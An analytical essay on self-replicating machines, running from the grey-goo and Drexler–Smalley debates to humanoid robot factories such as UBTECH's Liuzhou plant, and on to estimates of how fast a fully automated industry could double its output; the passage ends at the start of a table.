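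His defence against the dust was a fleet of 88,000 tonnes of flying nanorobots that would drag fine nets through the atmosphere. The defenders would not replicate. They could stop a population from growing if

M(defenders) ≥ (t / τ) × M(replicators)

where t is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator, and τ is the time a replicator needs to copy itself. If t is 1 second and τ is 100 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold back 100 tonnes of replicators. Like the predator machines that NASA's 1980 team proposed, they would have to be ready before the replicators became too numerous. Freitas's reassurance therefore depends partly on machines that are as hypothetical as the threat.

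He also called for an international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, and for continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth by satellite. Unlike Drexler in 1986, he thought it very unlikely that such machines would appear by accident, because they would be so hard to design.

### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers could not work. He made his case in Scientific American in September 2001, in the same issue as Drexler's article, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). He argued that an assembler would have to hold several neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction. It would need many fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space because they too are made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, so the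 assembler might be unable to release an atom.

Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and the three that followed. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and their atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, build precise structures without fingers.

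Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. To do without water, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

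Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes. He now described desktop "nanofactories" in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices would join molecules into small parts and small parts into larger ones. Holding the molecules in position would prevent unwanted reactions. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and he expected mechanical control to extend what they could do.

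In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but not the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few of the directions they can move in. Something has to surround the molecules and guide them, much as an enzyme does. He expected very few reactions to work reliably with Drexler's method.

Drexler had the better argument about the fingers and water that Smalley said assemblers would need. Drexler's designs did not use such fingers, and much of industrial chemistry works without water. *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), from the Foresight Institute, which he cofounded, reported that he had still not found a scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water. According to The New Atlantis (2004), nobody had sustained a scientific case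 against Drexler's ideas.

But Smalley's last point applied with or without water. Drexler could cite calculations but no machine that had carried out even a short series of the reactions he needed, and an assembler would need a great many different ones. Errors would also add up. At one error in a million steps, a billion-atom machine built atom by atom would contain about a thousand mistakes. Drexler said that in his 1992 book "Nanosystems" he had dealt with errors through redundancy and had expected far higher reliability, but only experiments could show whether he was right.

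Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about the effects of talking about the dangers. Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 school pupils in Houston and read 30 of their essays. Nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. He accused Drexler of scaring children. Drexler thought false assurances would cause a worse backlash later. Both wanted nanotechnology research to continue, and each thought the other was putting it at risk.

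### Factories instead of free-living replicators

In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not require small machines that replicate on their own. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained that systems without such machines would be simpler and more efficient. The journal's publisher, the Institute of Physics, announced the paper in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) as an admission by the man who had first raised the alarm, but added that runaway replicators remained theoretically possible.

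The change was smaller than the announcement suggested, because Drexler had already described factories of this kind in 1992. But it removed the main reason for building anything like grey goo. A free-living replicator would have to find its own fuel, process whatever material it met, and carry its own computer and instructions, while a nanofactory could receive purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. Phoenix and Drexler proposed factories that could not move about, run on natural resources or change gradually by mutation, so a leak from one would not spread through the environment.

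Growth could still be exponential. A nanofactory could make the parts of another, though it would depend on people for supplies. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar arrangement with tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces. The arms on each surface build more on the other, so their number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. But the arms need outside power, signals from a computer and parts from a chip-making process, and cutting off any of these stops the growth.

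Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could build a dangerous replicator deliberately, so they wanted a ban on building anything like one. The Foresight Institute's existing guidelines for developers had similar aims. Phoenix and Drexler thought such a replicator would be very difficult to build and that few people would have a reason to try. They were more worried about ordinary weapons, which the same technology could produce quickly and in large numbers.

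This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because showing that a dangerous machine is unnecessary does not stop anyone from making it. The ban would also need enforcement, and a nanofactory that can make a wide range of products might also be able to make the banned machine.

### Does the same answer work for robot factories?

Factories where robots build robots don't need free-living replicators either. They stand on known sites, draw power from a grid and take deliveries by road. A robot that left the factory would have no supply of motors or chips for building copies of itself, so the argument against accidental escape is at least as strong for robots as for nanomachines.

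The safety conditions for nanofactories are harder to apply to robots. A nanofactory can do useful work while fixed in place and fed with purified chemicals, but robots are useful largely because they can move and work in many settings. If robots also ran enough mines and power stations, the robot factory and its suppliers would together sustain themselves on natural resources, as grey goo would, although no single robot could. Calling such a system contained would mean little, since it might include much of a country's industry.

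The incentives also differ, because hardly anyone would profit from a nanomachine that eats leaves, while a manufacturer can profit from each step that replaces labour or an outside supplier. A series of these steps can lead towards a self-sufficient system even if nobody wants one. Freitas's monitoring would be little help, because anyone can already see a new factory. Everyone would want to destroy grey goo, but a factory's owners, customers and government may all want it to expand.

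*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post, argues that robot factories able to copy themselves without people would have much the same practical consequences as Drexler's machines, even if molecular assemblers are impossible. A commenter replies that this skips a stage in which machines make most of their own parts but still need processed inputs from the wider economy. The commenter guesses that a machine shop might take about five years to replicate everything in it except what it cannot realistically make, such as its electronics and hardest cutting tools. The objection is sound. People can slow the growth during that stage by withholding the missing parts, and the robot factories of 2026 have not got past it.

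Phoenix and Drexler's answer rules out robots that escape and multiply in the wild, for now and probably for a long time, but it leaves open the possibility that people will deliberately build a system, let it grow and later find it hard to stop.

### No working assembler

Nobody has publicly shown a working molecular assembler. Drexler's proposed replicator would build a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals in 17 minutes, and each copy could make another, but none of this comes from an experiment.

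Drexler later called the goal "atomically precise manufacturing" because "nanotechnology" had come to mean mostly unrelated work on materials and small devices. Open Philanthropy (2015) summarised a conversation in which the new term referred to arrays of tiny devices that guide the motion of reactive molecules, as in his nanofactories.

In 1989 researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to position 35 individual xenon atoms on a cold metal surface, spelling the company's name. The microscope was far larger than the pattern it made, and the atoms rested on the surface without forming a solid part. An assembler would have to make strong bonds of many kinds, millions of times over, and also produce the tools that make those bonds.

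Freitas and Merkle spent years studying how to build diamond-like structures this way. Another commenter on the forum post, who followed the work, recalls that it "petered out" because diamond surfaces were so difficult to work with. One person's recollection is weak evidence about the whole field, but it is consistent with the lack of a working device. The same commenter thinks engineered biology is more promising, because cells already use the random motion of molecules, which a rigid machine would have to resist.

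Living cells prove that molecular machines can replicate, but they don't prove that the kind Drexler proposed could. Some accounts of how automated industry might grow include nanotechnology, but only at a late stage, after robots of ordinary size have taken over much of the work.

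## Humanoid robot factories that use robots on the line

Robot arms have helped make robot arms for about 25 years. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used them this way at plants near Mount Fuji since 2001. The plants are often said to have made 50 robots a day in their early years, with the machines running unattended for up to 30 days. In 2022 the Swiss-Swedish company ABB opened a factory in Shanghai where robots drive screws, assemble parts and move materials for new robots. At both companies, people still design the robots, maintain the lines and buy parts from other firms.

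These loops have not made robot arm production grow quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025 and that yearly output doubles about every eight years. Using robots can make arms cheaper to produce, but manufacturers still make only as many as customers will buy.

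Humanoid robots have revived interest in robots that build robots because they might take over any job on the line. Shelves, aisles, workbenches and tools in most factories suit the human body, so a robot with roughly the same shape could in principle replace people one task at a time, without anyone rebuilding the factory. Several humanoid makers have said they use their robots to build more robots, or plan to.

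### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

The clearest case is a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, that the Shenzhen robot maker UBTECH opened on 12 September 2026. According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, it covers 14,000 square metres and makes the company's Walker S and Cruzr robots for industry. UBTECH says the plant can make more than 10,000 robots a year, finishing one every 10 minutes.

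The work runs in four stages:

1. Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots take boxes off pallets, stack them, load materials and carry them. Driverless vehicles and forklifts move parts between the stages.
2. For final assembly, each new robot sits on a workbench that turns through 360 degrees. Lifting machines handle the heavy parts, and robot arms built to work beside people do some of the assembly.
3. The finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests and then through a brightly lit tunnel, where an inspection looks for flaws on its surface.
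4. An automated warehouse of 65 square metres stores up to 112 robots.

Software that UBTECH developed with the German company Siemens schedules the work, sends out materials and records the parts and test results for each robot.

So UBTECH's own robots mostly fetch and carry. People still work in assembly, and Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* reports that the robot arms there help them tighten screws and finish parts. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) also describes the Cruzr robots as working with human operators.

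The plant is a production loop because Cruzr robots help make Cruzr robots. But the plant doesn't depend on them, since UBTECH could easily hire people to move the boxes instead.

UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do by themselves, according to the Latvian news site MixNews. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* adds that the company has not fully published how long the robots run without stopping, how often people step in, or what maintenance costs. Without these figures, nobody outside UBTECH can tell whether the robots save much labour or mainly serve as an advertisement.

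### What ten minutes means

The plant's takt time, the interval between two finished robots, is ten minutes. Each robot takes far longer than that to complete. The tests alone last more than four hours, so at full speed at least 24 robots must be under test at any moment.

Each robot needs more than 2,000 screws, in about 50 kinds. If driving a screw takes five seconds, the screws for one robot take nearly three hours. To finish a robot every 10 minutes, the plant would need about 17 screwdrivers working at the same time without a break. Suppliers may do some of this work before the parts arrive.

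The capacity and the takt time are consistent if the plant works one shift a day. Making 10,000 robots at one every 10 minutes takes about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. Running day and night all year, the same line would make about 52,000.

The floor area is plausible too. UBTECH plans to make about 0.7 robots a year per square metre. Denain and Rivière estimate roughly 1 robot a year per square metre for the American company Agility Robotics' factory, after reducing its stated target by 40 percent. They estimate slightly more than 1 vehicle a year per square metre for car plants.

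All of this describes what the plant could do. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened. At its design speed, Liuzhou could make that many in 19 shifts. The company has raised its 2026 target for Walker S shipments to 5,000, which is half the plant's yearly capacity. The warehouse would fill in less than 19 hours of production, so the plant can't build far ahead of orders. UBTECH also lost 339 million yuan (about $50 million) in the first half of 2026, which limits how long it could pay to build robots that nobody had ordered.

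### Half as efficient as a worker

In January 2026, UBTECH said that its Walker S2 robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The company hopes to reach 80 percent of human efficiency by 2027.

A slow robot can still be useful because it can work longer than an eight-hour shift. UBTECH claims that the Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. If it worked 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, it would do as much as a person does in 10 hours.

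That assumes the robot seldom needs help. In a laboratory test, a UBTECH research system for unloading goods succeeded only 75 percent of the time. AgiBot, a Shanghai company that is now the largest maker of humanoids, reports much better results from an electronics factory in Nanchang. According to CGTN (2026), its robots there take about 18 seconds for each task and succeed more than 98.5 percent of the time. But at that pace a robot does 200 tasks an hour, so a failure rate of 1.5 percent would mean three failures an hour. Unless the robot can correct its own mistakes, someone would have to help it about every 20 minutes. CGTN also reports an output of roughly 300 units an hour, which one robot could reach at that pace only by handling more than one unit at a time.

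Speed is probably not what stops humanoids from building humanoids. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its factory. If the factory makes 6,000 robots a year, as Denain and Rivière's marked-down figure implies, and each person works 2,000 hours, a robot takes roughly 170 hours of labour. With staffing like that of a large car or battery plant, it would take 8 to 24 hours. A humanoid working 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would do the equivalent of 2,000 hours of human labour, enough to assemble 12 more robots even at 170 hours each.

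It would have to be able to do every job in the plant, though, including wiring, adjustment and repair. No company has shown this.

The saving would also be small. UBTECH earned about 640,000 yuan, or $96,000, for each full-size humanoid it sold in the first half of 2026, including related services. If factory labour costs, say, $10 an hour, 170 hours would cost $1,700, less than 2 percent of that sum. Most of the remaining labour goes into parts that other companies make, so a plant with no staff would still depend on the people who make motors, gearboxes, batteries and chips.

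### Capacity and output at other companies

In late March 2026, Leju Robotics and the equipment maker Dongfang Precision opened a production line in Foshan. *Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026) calls it China's first automated line able to make more than 10,000 humanoids a year. Six months later, UBTECH claimed that a plant of the same capacity was a world first.

Calling the Foshan line "automated" may be an overstatement. Xpert.Digital, a consultant's blog and a fairly weak source, reports that people there wire the delicate electronics by hand, adjust the workstations and clamp finished robots into test equipment, while driverless vehicles carry parts between stations. Leju shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of the year, which a line making 10,000 a year would produce in about three and a half weeks.

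XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, is at an earlier stage and plans to try out its first mass-produced IRON robots in some of its own showrooms, where they will not help to build other robots. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2026 that the trials would start in early 2027 and sales to other businesses would follow in the second quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*.

PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of small home robots, shows that output can rise quickly without any such loop. The company does not claim that its robots build one another, but it does claim to have gone from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in 14 days, as Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports. That would be one robot every four minutes, day and night. At that rate, the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight.

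Western companies have made larger promises and shipped fewer robots.

| Company | Plan or target | What it had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Figure (US) | In 2025, a line for up to 12,000 humanoids a year, with its own robots doing some of the work | A robot loaded metal parts for welding at a BMW plant for ten months |
| Apptronik (US) | In 2025, the contract manufacturer Jabil would build its Apollo robots and try them out in its own factories, where they might later help to build more | An agreement and plans for trials |
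| Tesla (US) | In January 2026, a line in California that would eventually make a million Optimus robots a year | Elon Musk said at the time that Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of factory work |
| 1X (US and Norway) | In 2025, a deal to supply up to 10,000 NEO robots by 2030 to companies owned by the investor EQT | An agreement on supply, which is not output |
| Agile Robots (Germany) | In 2025, production of its humanoid in Bavaria from 2026 | A robot shown to the public |

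Figure's work at BMW is the best evidence in the table. According to MixNews, the robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them for welding, and it contributed to more than 30,000 cars in 2025. This shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive task at factory pace for months. But the product was a car, so the work was not part of a loop in which robots build robots, and building a humanoid involves many tasks that are more delicate than placing a metal part.

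WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (August 2026) reported that the two leading Chinese makers shipped far more humanoids than Tesla, Figure and Agility.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, announced in 2025 that it would use humanoids at a Houston plant that makes AI servers for Nvidia, after training robots to pick up and place objects and plug in cables. Developers use such servers to train the software that controls robots, so the humanoids would help make something needed to produce robots, though they would not build robots themselves. Nvidia's chips would still come from elsewhere.

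The chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its chip plants, and UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. MERICS describes this as a potential two-way supply arrangement. If the robots became essential to making the chips, it would be a step towards closing the largest gap in every replicating system so far, which is chip production. For now, MERICS counts UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and tests of the concept.

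### How many humanoids exist

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They warn against relying on this trend because it started from a few hundred robots, and most customers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots could do little useful work.

Output has kept rising fast in 2026, but sources disagree on the total. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three conflicting counts for the first half of the year. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports a fourth, from the market research firm IDC. An official from China's industry ministry gave a still higher number in October, according to China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026).

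| Source of the count | What it covers | Humanoids, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipments worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |
| China's industry ministry | Production in China by the end of June | More than 40,000, perhaps including earlier years |

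Sales figures for humanoid robots depend partly on what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH says it sold 16,123 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint credits it with only about 1,000. The difference is presumably small robots, such as those UBTECH sells for education and entertainment.

Ведомости's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports the newest figures, which come from Counterpoint. Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Compared with the average quarter in the first half of the year, the third-quarter total implies a doubling time of about eight months, so the industry is still growing quickly, though somewhat more slowly than in the earlier trend.

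Few of these robots work in factories. Counterpoint estimated that in the first half of the year more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research, education and training-data collection, and 13 percent to manufacturing, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*. That is about 2,900 robots across all manufacturing, and only some of them can be making robots. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses combined at more than 70 percent, but this category may include robots that greet visitors or perform in shops.

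UBTECH's growth followed the same pattern. Its share of the third-quarter total comes to about 3,200 robots, three times Counterpoint's count for the whole first half. Vedomosti attributes the rise to a new line of robots that interact with visitors. Counterpoint found that factories and warehouses were still mostly running trials, and it expected more noticeable growth there in the first half of 2027.

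Sales to theme parks, shops and laboratories currently explain the growth in humanoids much better than the robots' own labour does. If those customers stopped buying, the robots on the line would not keep the factories running.

### Drexler's case against humanoids on the line

Drexler, who proposed the molecular assembler, doubts that humanoids are well suited to building machines. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that they are costly, clumsy and slow, and that factories full of them are easy to imagine but unrealistic. Real mass production splits a job into a long chain of simple movements, each done by a cheap device that does nothing else.

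He illustrates this with a product that needs 1,000 movements. A chain of 1,000 single-movement devices can work on 1,000 products at once, so it does the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device is 10 times as fast as a robot, the chain matches 10,000 robots. If each device also costs a hundredth as much as a robot, the chain costs as much as 10 robots and produces 1,000 times as much as they would.

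This works only when the factory makes enormous numbers of the same thing. Suppose a device takes one second to make its movement and a robot takes ten. At Liuzhou a new humanoid comes off the line every 600 seconds, so each device would stand idle for 599 of them. In 600 seconds, one robot could make 60 different movements, and 17 robots could make all 1,000. The chain still costs as much as 10 robots, so its advantage shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to less than 2. Designing 1,000 devices could easily cost more than the chain saves, especially as UBTECH makes several models on one line and replaced the Walker S2 with a new generation in November 2026.

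At these volumes, a mixture of machines makes sense, and UBTECH seems to agree. Screwdriving stations control the depth and force of each screw, driverless forklifts move pallets, and the humanoids handle boxes that arrive in varying positions. Drexler calls jobs like the humanoids' "residual" human jobs, since simpler machines already do most of the movements in a factory.

His argument is much stronger for parts. Factories already make screws, bearings and gears by the million, mostly with specialised machines. A humanoid could load metal into a gear-cutting machine and take away the finished gears, but the machine would still do the cutting.

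Drexler expects AI to matter most in design. Specialised machinery is expensive because engineers must design many unique devices and then work out how to make their parts. If AI did the design and wrote the instructions, computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers could make the parts with little labour. Machines would then make the machines that make products, and few of them would look human. He sees robots with human-like skill as useful mainly for assembling these one-off machines. He considers this assembly among the hardest tasks to automate and among the least important, because it is rarely needed.

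If the aim is cheap goods, it doesn't matter that a few rare tasks still need people, but in a system that is supposed to replicate without people, rare tasks matter as much as common ones. A factory that needs a technician for one hour a month has almost no labour costs, but it will eventually stop without one. Drexler himself assumes that people would help where necessary.

If he is right, machine tools that make parts for other machine tools would be a better sign of how close industry is to reproducing itself than the number of humanoids, which is a poor measure. These tools attract far less attention than humanoids.

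### Factories, gearboxes and a ceiling of 500,000

Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They first looked at past emergencies. American fighter plane output was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War, and then by a factor of 2.8 a year. For Soviet tanks, the yearly growth factor rose from 1.3 to 1.9. In the cases they consider most comparable, the growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. Even with massive government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

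Making more robots also requires new factories. In China, a company in a hurry could build one in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, or 1,000 plants with the output planned for Liuzhou. Building the 20 large factories would take about 40,000 people.

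Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each component with the number in a typical humanoid. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are in sufficient supply. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes, or reducers, which turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint.

| Gearbox | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
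|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A humanoid needs all three, so output can't exceed the lowest number. That number is about 30 times 2025 output and nearly eight times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. If output kept doubling every eight months, humanoid makers would reach it in about two years.

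The true ceiling today is lower, because the calculation counts every precision gearbox in the world as available for humanoids, although robot arms and other machines use them too. More skilful hands would lower the ceiling further. Denain and Rivière estimate that Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and think such hands could at least triple the number of gearboxes in a robot.

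But this limit can rise as gearbox production expands. Gearboxes need micrometre accuracy, whereas chips need nanometre accuracy and clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already expanding, and Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand surged from the end of 2027, they think the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

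Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTECH, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components without Chinese suppliers would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage. The company says that more than 93 percent of the supply chain for its newest robot, the Walker S3, is Chinese. That figure measures national self-sufficiency and has little to do with closure, since people in other companies make those parts. It also comes without a unit, so it could be a share of parts, suppliers or spending.

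The Epoch AI study deliberately leaves out robots that build robots. It assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and it does not consider how a superintelligent AI in charge of the expansion might change it. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up the expansion eventually by assembling other robots, helping to build factories and making components, but only after companies have put many capable robots to work. Estimating how fast a fully automated industry could then grow requires a separate calculation.

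The gearbox figures suggest that to raise the ceiling of 500,000, robots would have to work in the factories that make gearboxes, and then in those that make the machines for cutting and grinding gears. Adding a thousand more humanoids to carry boxes at Liuzhou would not raise it.

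## How fast a fully automated industry could double

No fully automated industry exists. If AI and robots could do all the work of making every part of a robot, along with the mining, chip making, construction and repair this requires, physical output could double roughly once a year, compared with once in decades now, according to two sets of estimates.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the earlier estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses "industrial explosion" to mean rapidly accelerating physical growth driven by robot factories that build more robot factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used much more data in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

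Davidson and Hadshar expect an array of factories to replicate together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, much like Butler's society of steam engines. Neither estimate requires a robot that can copy itself.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do office work could also run a steel mill, because the hard part of physical work is control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. This is decent evidence that robot bodies can do many jobs, but not that they can do every job in industry, or do it cheaply. Binder says that current AI is not close to AGI.

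### One plant that builds more plant

A company that builds a second factory today also needs a second staff. If every company built one at once, there would be too few workers to run the new machines. Binder gives this as one reason Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If industry could make its own workers, its growth would depend on how fast its physical capital (buildings, machines and infrastructure) could produce more of itself.

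Imagine an automated industry with plant worth 100. In a year it makes goods worth 120, uses up 50 in materials and energy, and loses 8 to wear. That leaves 62 for new plant, so the industry grows at a rate *g* of 0.62 a year. If the new plant starts work at once and the owners reinvest everything,

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* = 0.693 / 0.62 ≈ 1.1 years

If the owners added all the new plant at the end of each year instead, doubling would take about 1.4 years. If the plant ran for twice as many hours, it would make 240 and use 100 in inputs. With wear still at 8, that would leave 132, and the plant would double in just over six months. These sums leave out wages. In a real industry, wages would take a large part of the 62, and workers would spend most of that money on things other than machinery.

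### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin with AI directing human workers, for instance by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice in real time. They estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a one-time gain of about tenfold.

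This is probably too high. The first two factors overlap, since a well-run firm gets more out of each worker. American plant data also suggest a smaller gap between firms, with the plant at the 90th percentile getting roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. And doubling the workers can't double output with the same machines unless those machines were idle half the time.

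In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, which is their sales minus the inputs they bought. (The note prints both figures in billions, but a single large carmaker sells more than that.) At that rate, manufacturers would take about two years to produce new capital worth as much as their existing capital. Davidson and Hadshar think that round-the-clock operation would make up for the cost of robots and building delays, and that superhuman AI managers might make production two to four times as fast. They conclude that doubling would take a year or less.

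The official figures therefore suggest a doubling time of about two years, and the rest of the estimated speed comes from a guess about AI management. Compounding would shorten this to about 1.4 years, ignoring wear, because new capital would start producing before the doubling was complete. But the comparison also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and these would have to double too.

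The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks by assuming a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker for all 8,760 hours of the year. According to 2026 figures, UBTECH's humanoids cost $96,000 each and work at half a person's speed. At the same $30 wage, one working 20 hours a day would take over ten months to pay for itself, assuming it could do the job and ignoring power and repairs.

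However, payback time differs from doubling time. The calculation values a robot's work at a human wage, which robots would drive down as they multiplied. And a robot that has earned back its price has not yet produced a second one, because the factories, mines and power supply must also expand. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this. Manufacturers now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, but an industry that doubled every year would have to recover it in one. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise their estimate to one or two years, but cheap AI thinking brings it back to about one.

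They trust this method less than the comparison of output and capital. In their appendix, they conclude that the initial doubling time is "on the order of a few years", but in the main text they put it at about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand for them was high.

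### Learning curves and fruit flies

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. If robots and the other machines became twice as easy to make, their number would grow twice as fast. In the industries they looked at, production had to double between one and ten times to halve the cost. For the economy as a whole, the figure was three. Computer chips, a famous exception, needed only a fifth of a doubling. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar think one to five doublings is likely.

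Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. If this continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so the learning curve must fail at some point before then.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the shortest possible doubling time. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains that direct fairly complicated behaviour. They therefore put the limit for machines at days or weeks. Industry would be using nanotechnology at that stage, since small objects are generally faster to make.

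One possible limit on growth is the number of robots the Earth can support. If robots as efficient as the human body used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. Depending on the learning curve, the doubling time at that point would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is absurd, so such a long extrapolation can tell us little.

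The comparison with animals has another weakness. Rats and flies multiply quickly on rich food that other organisms have made, whereas an industry with full closure has to start from ore and sunlight. It also has to make chips, which animals don't need. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single kind of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back everything else.

### From one sector to 398

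The growth rate of a single sector can greatly overstate how fast the whole economy can grow. In an economy that makes only machines and steel, for example, making 100 machines a year might take 50 machines and 50 tonnes of steel, and making that steel might take another 50 machines. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the machine factory alone appears to grow at a rate of 1.9 a year, because its 50 machines make 100 new ones while 5 wear out. But half of the new machines must go to the steelworks, or the factory will run out of steel. The whole economy uses 100 machines to make 100 new ones while 10 wear out, so it grows at a rate of only 0.9 a year.

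Von Neumann's model of economic growth shows how to find the fastest growth rate for an economy with any number of sectors. At that rate every sector grows equally fast, and the mix of output stays the same. In Binder's version,

(I − A − D) *x* = *g* B *x*

*x* lists the yearly output of each sector. For every dollar of a sector's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it needs to have. I is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is the output left after replacing used-up inputs and worn-out equipment, and the right side is the new equipment needed for every sector to grow at rate *g*. With only one sector, the figures from the earlier example give 1 − 50/120 − 8/120 = *g* × 100/120, so *g* is again 0.62.

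The numbers come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder used the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 sectors, and official figures on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

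His estimates depend heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. In the table below, each row adds a cost or delay to the rows above it. "Emergency" means staffing every plant around the clock, as in wartime, but with normal stops for maintenance. In the last column, the equipment never stops.

| Included in the estimate | Doubling time at current use (years) | Emergency use | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
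| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
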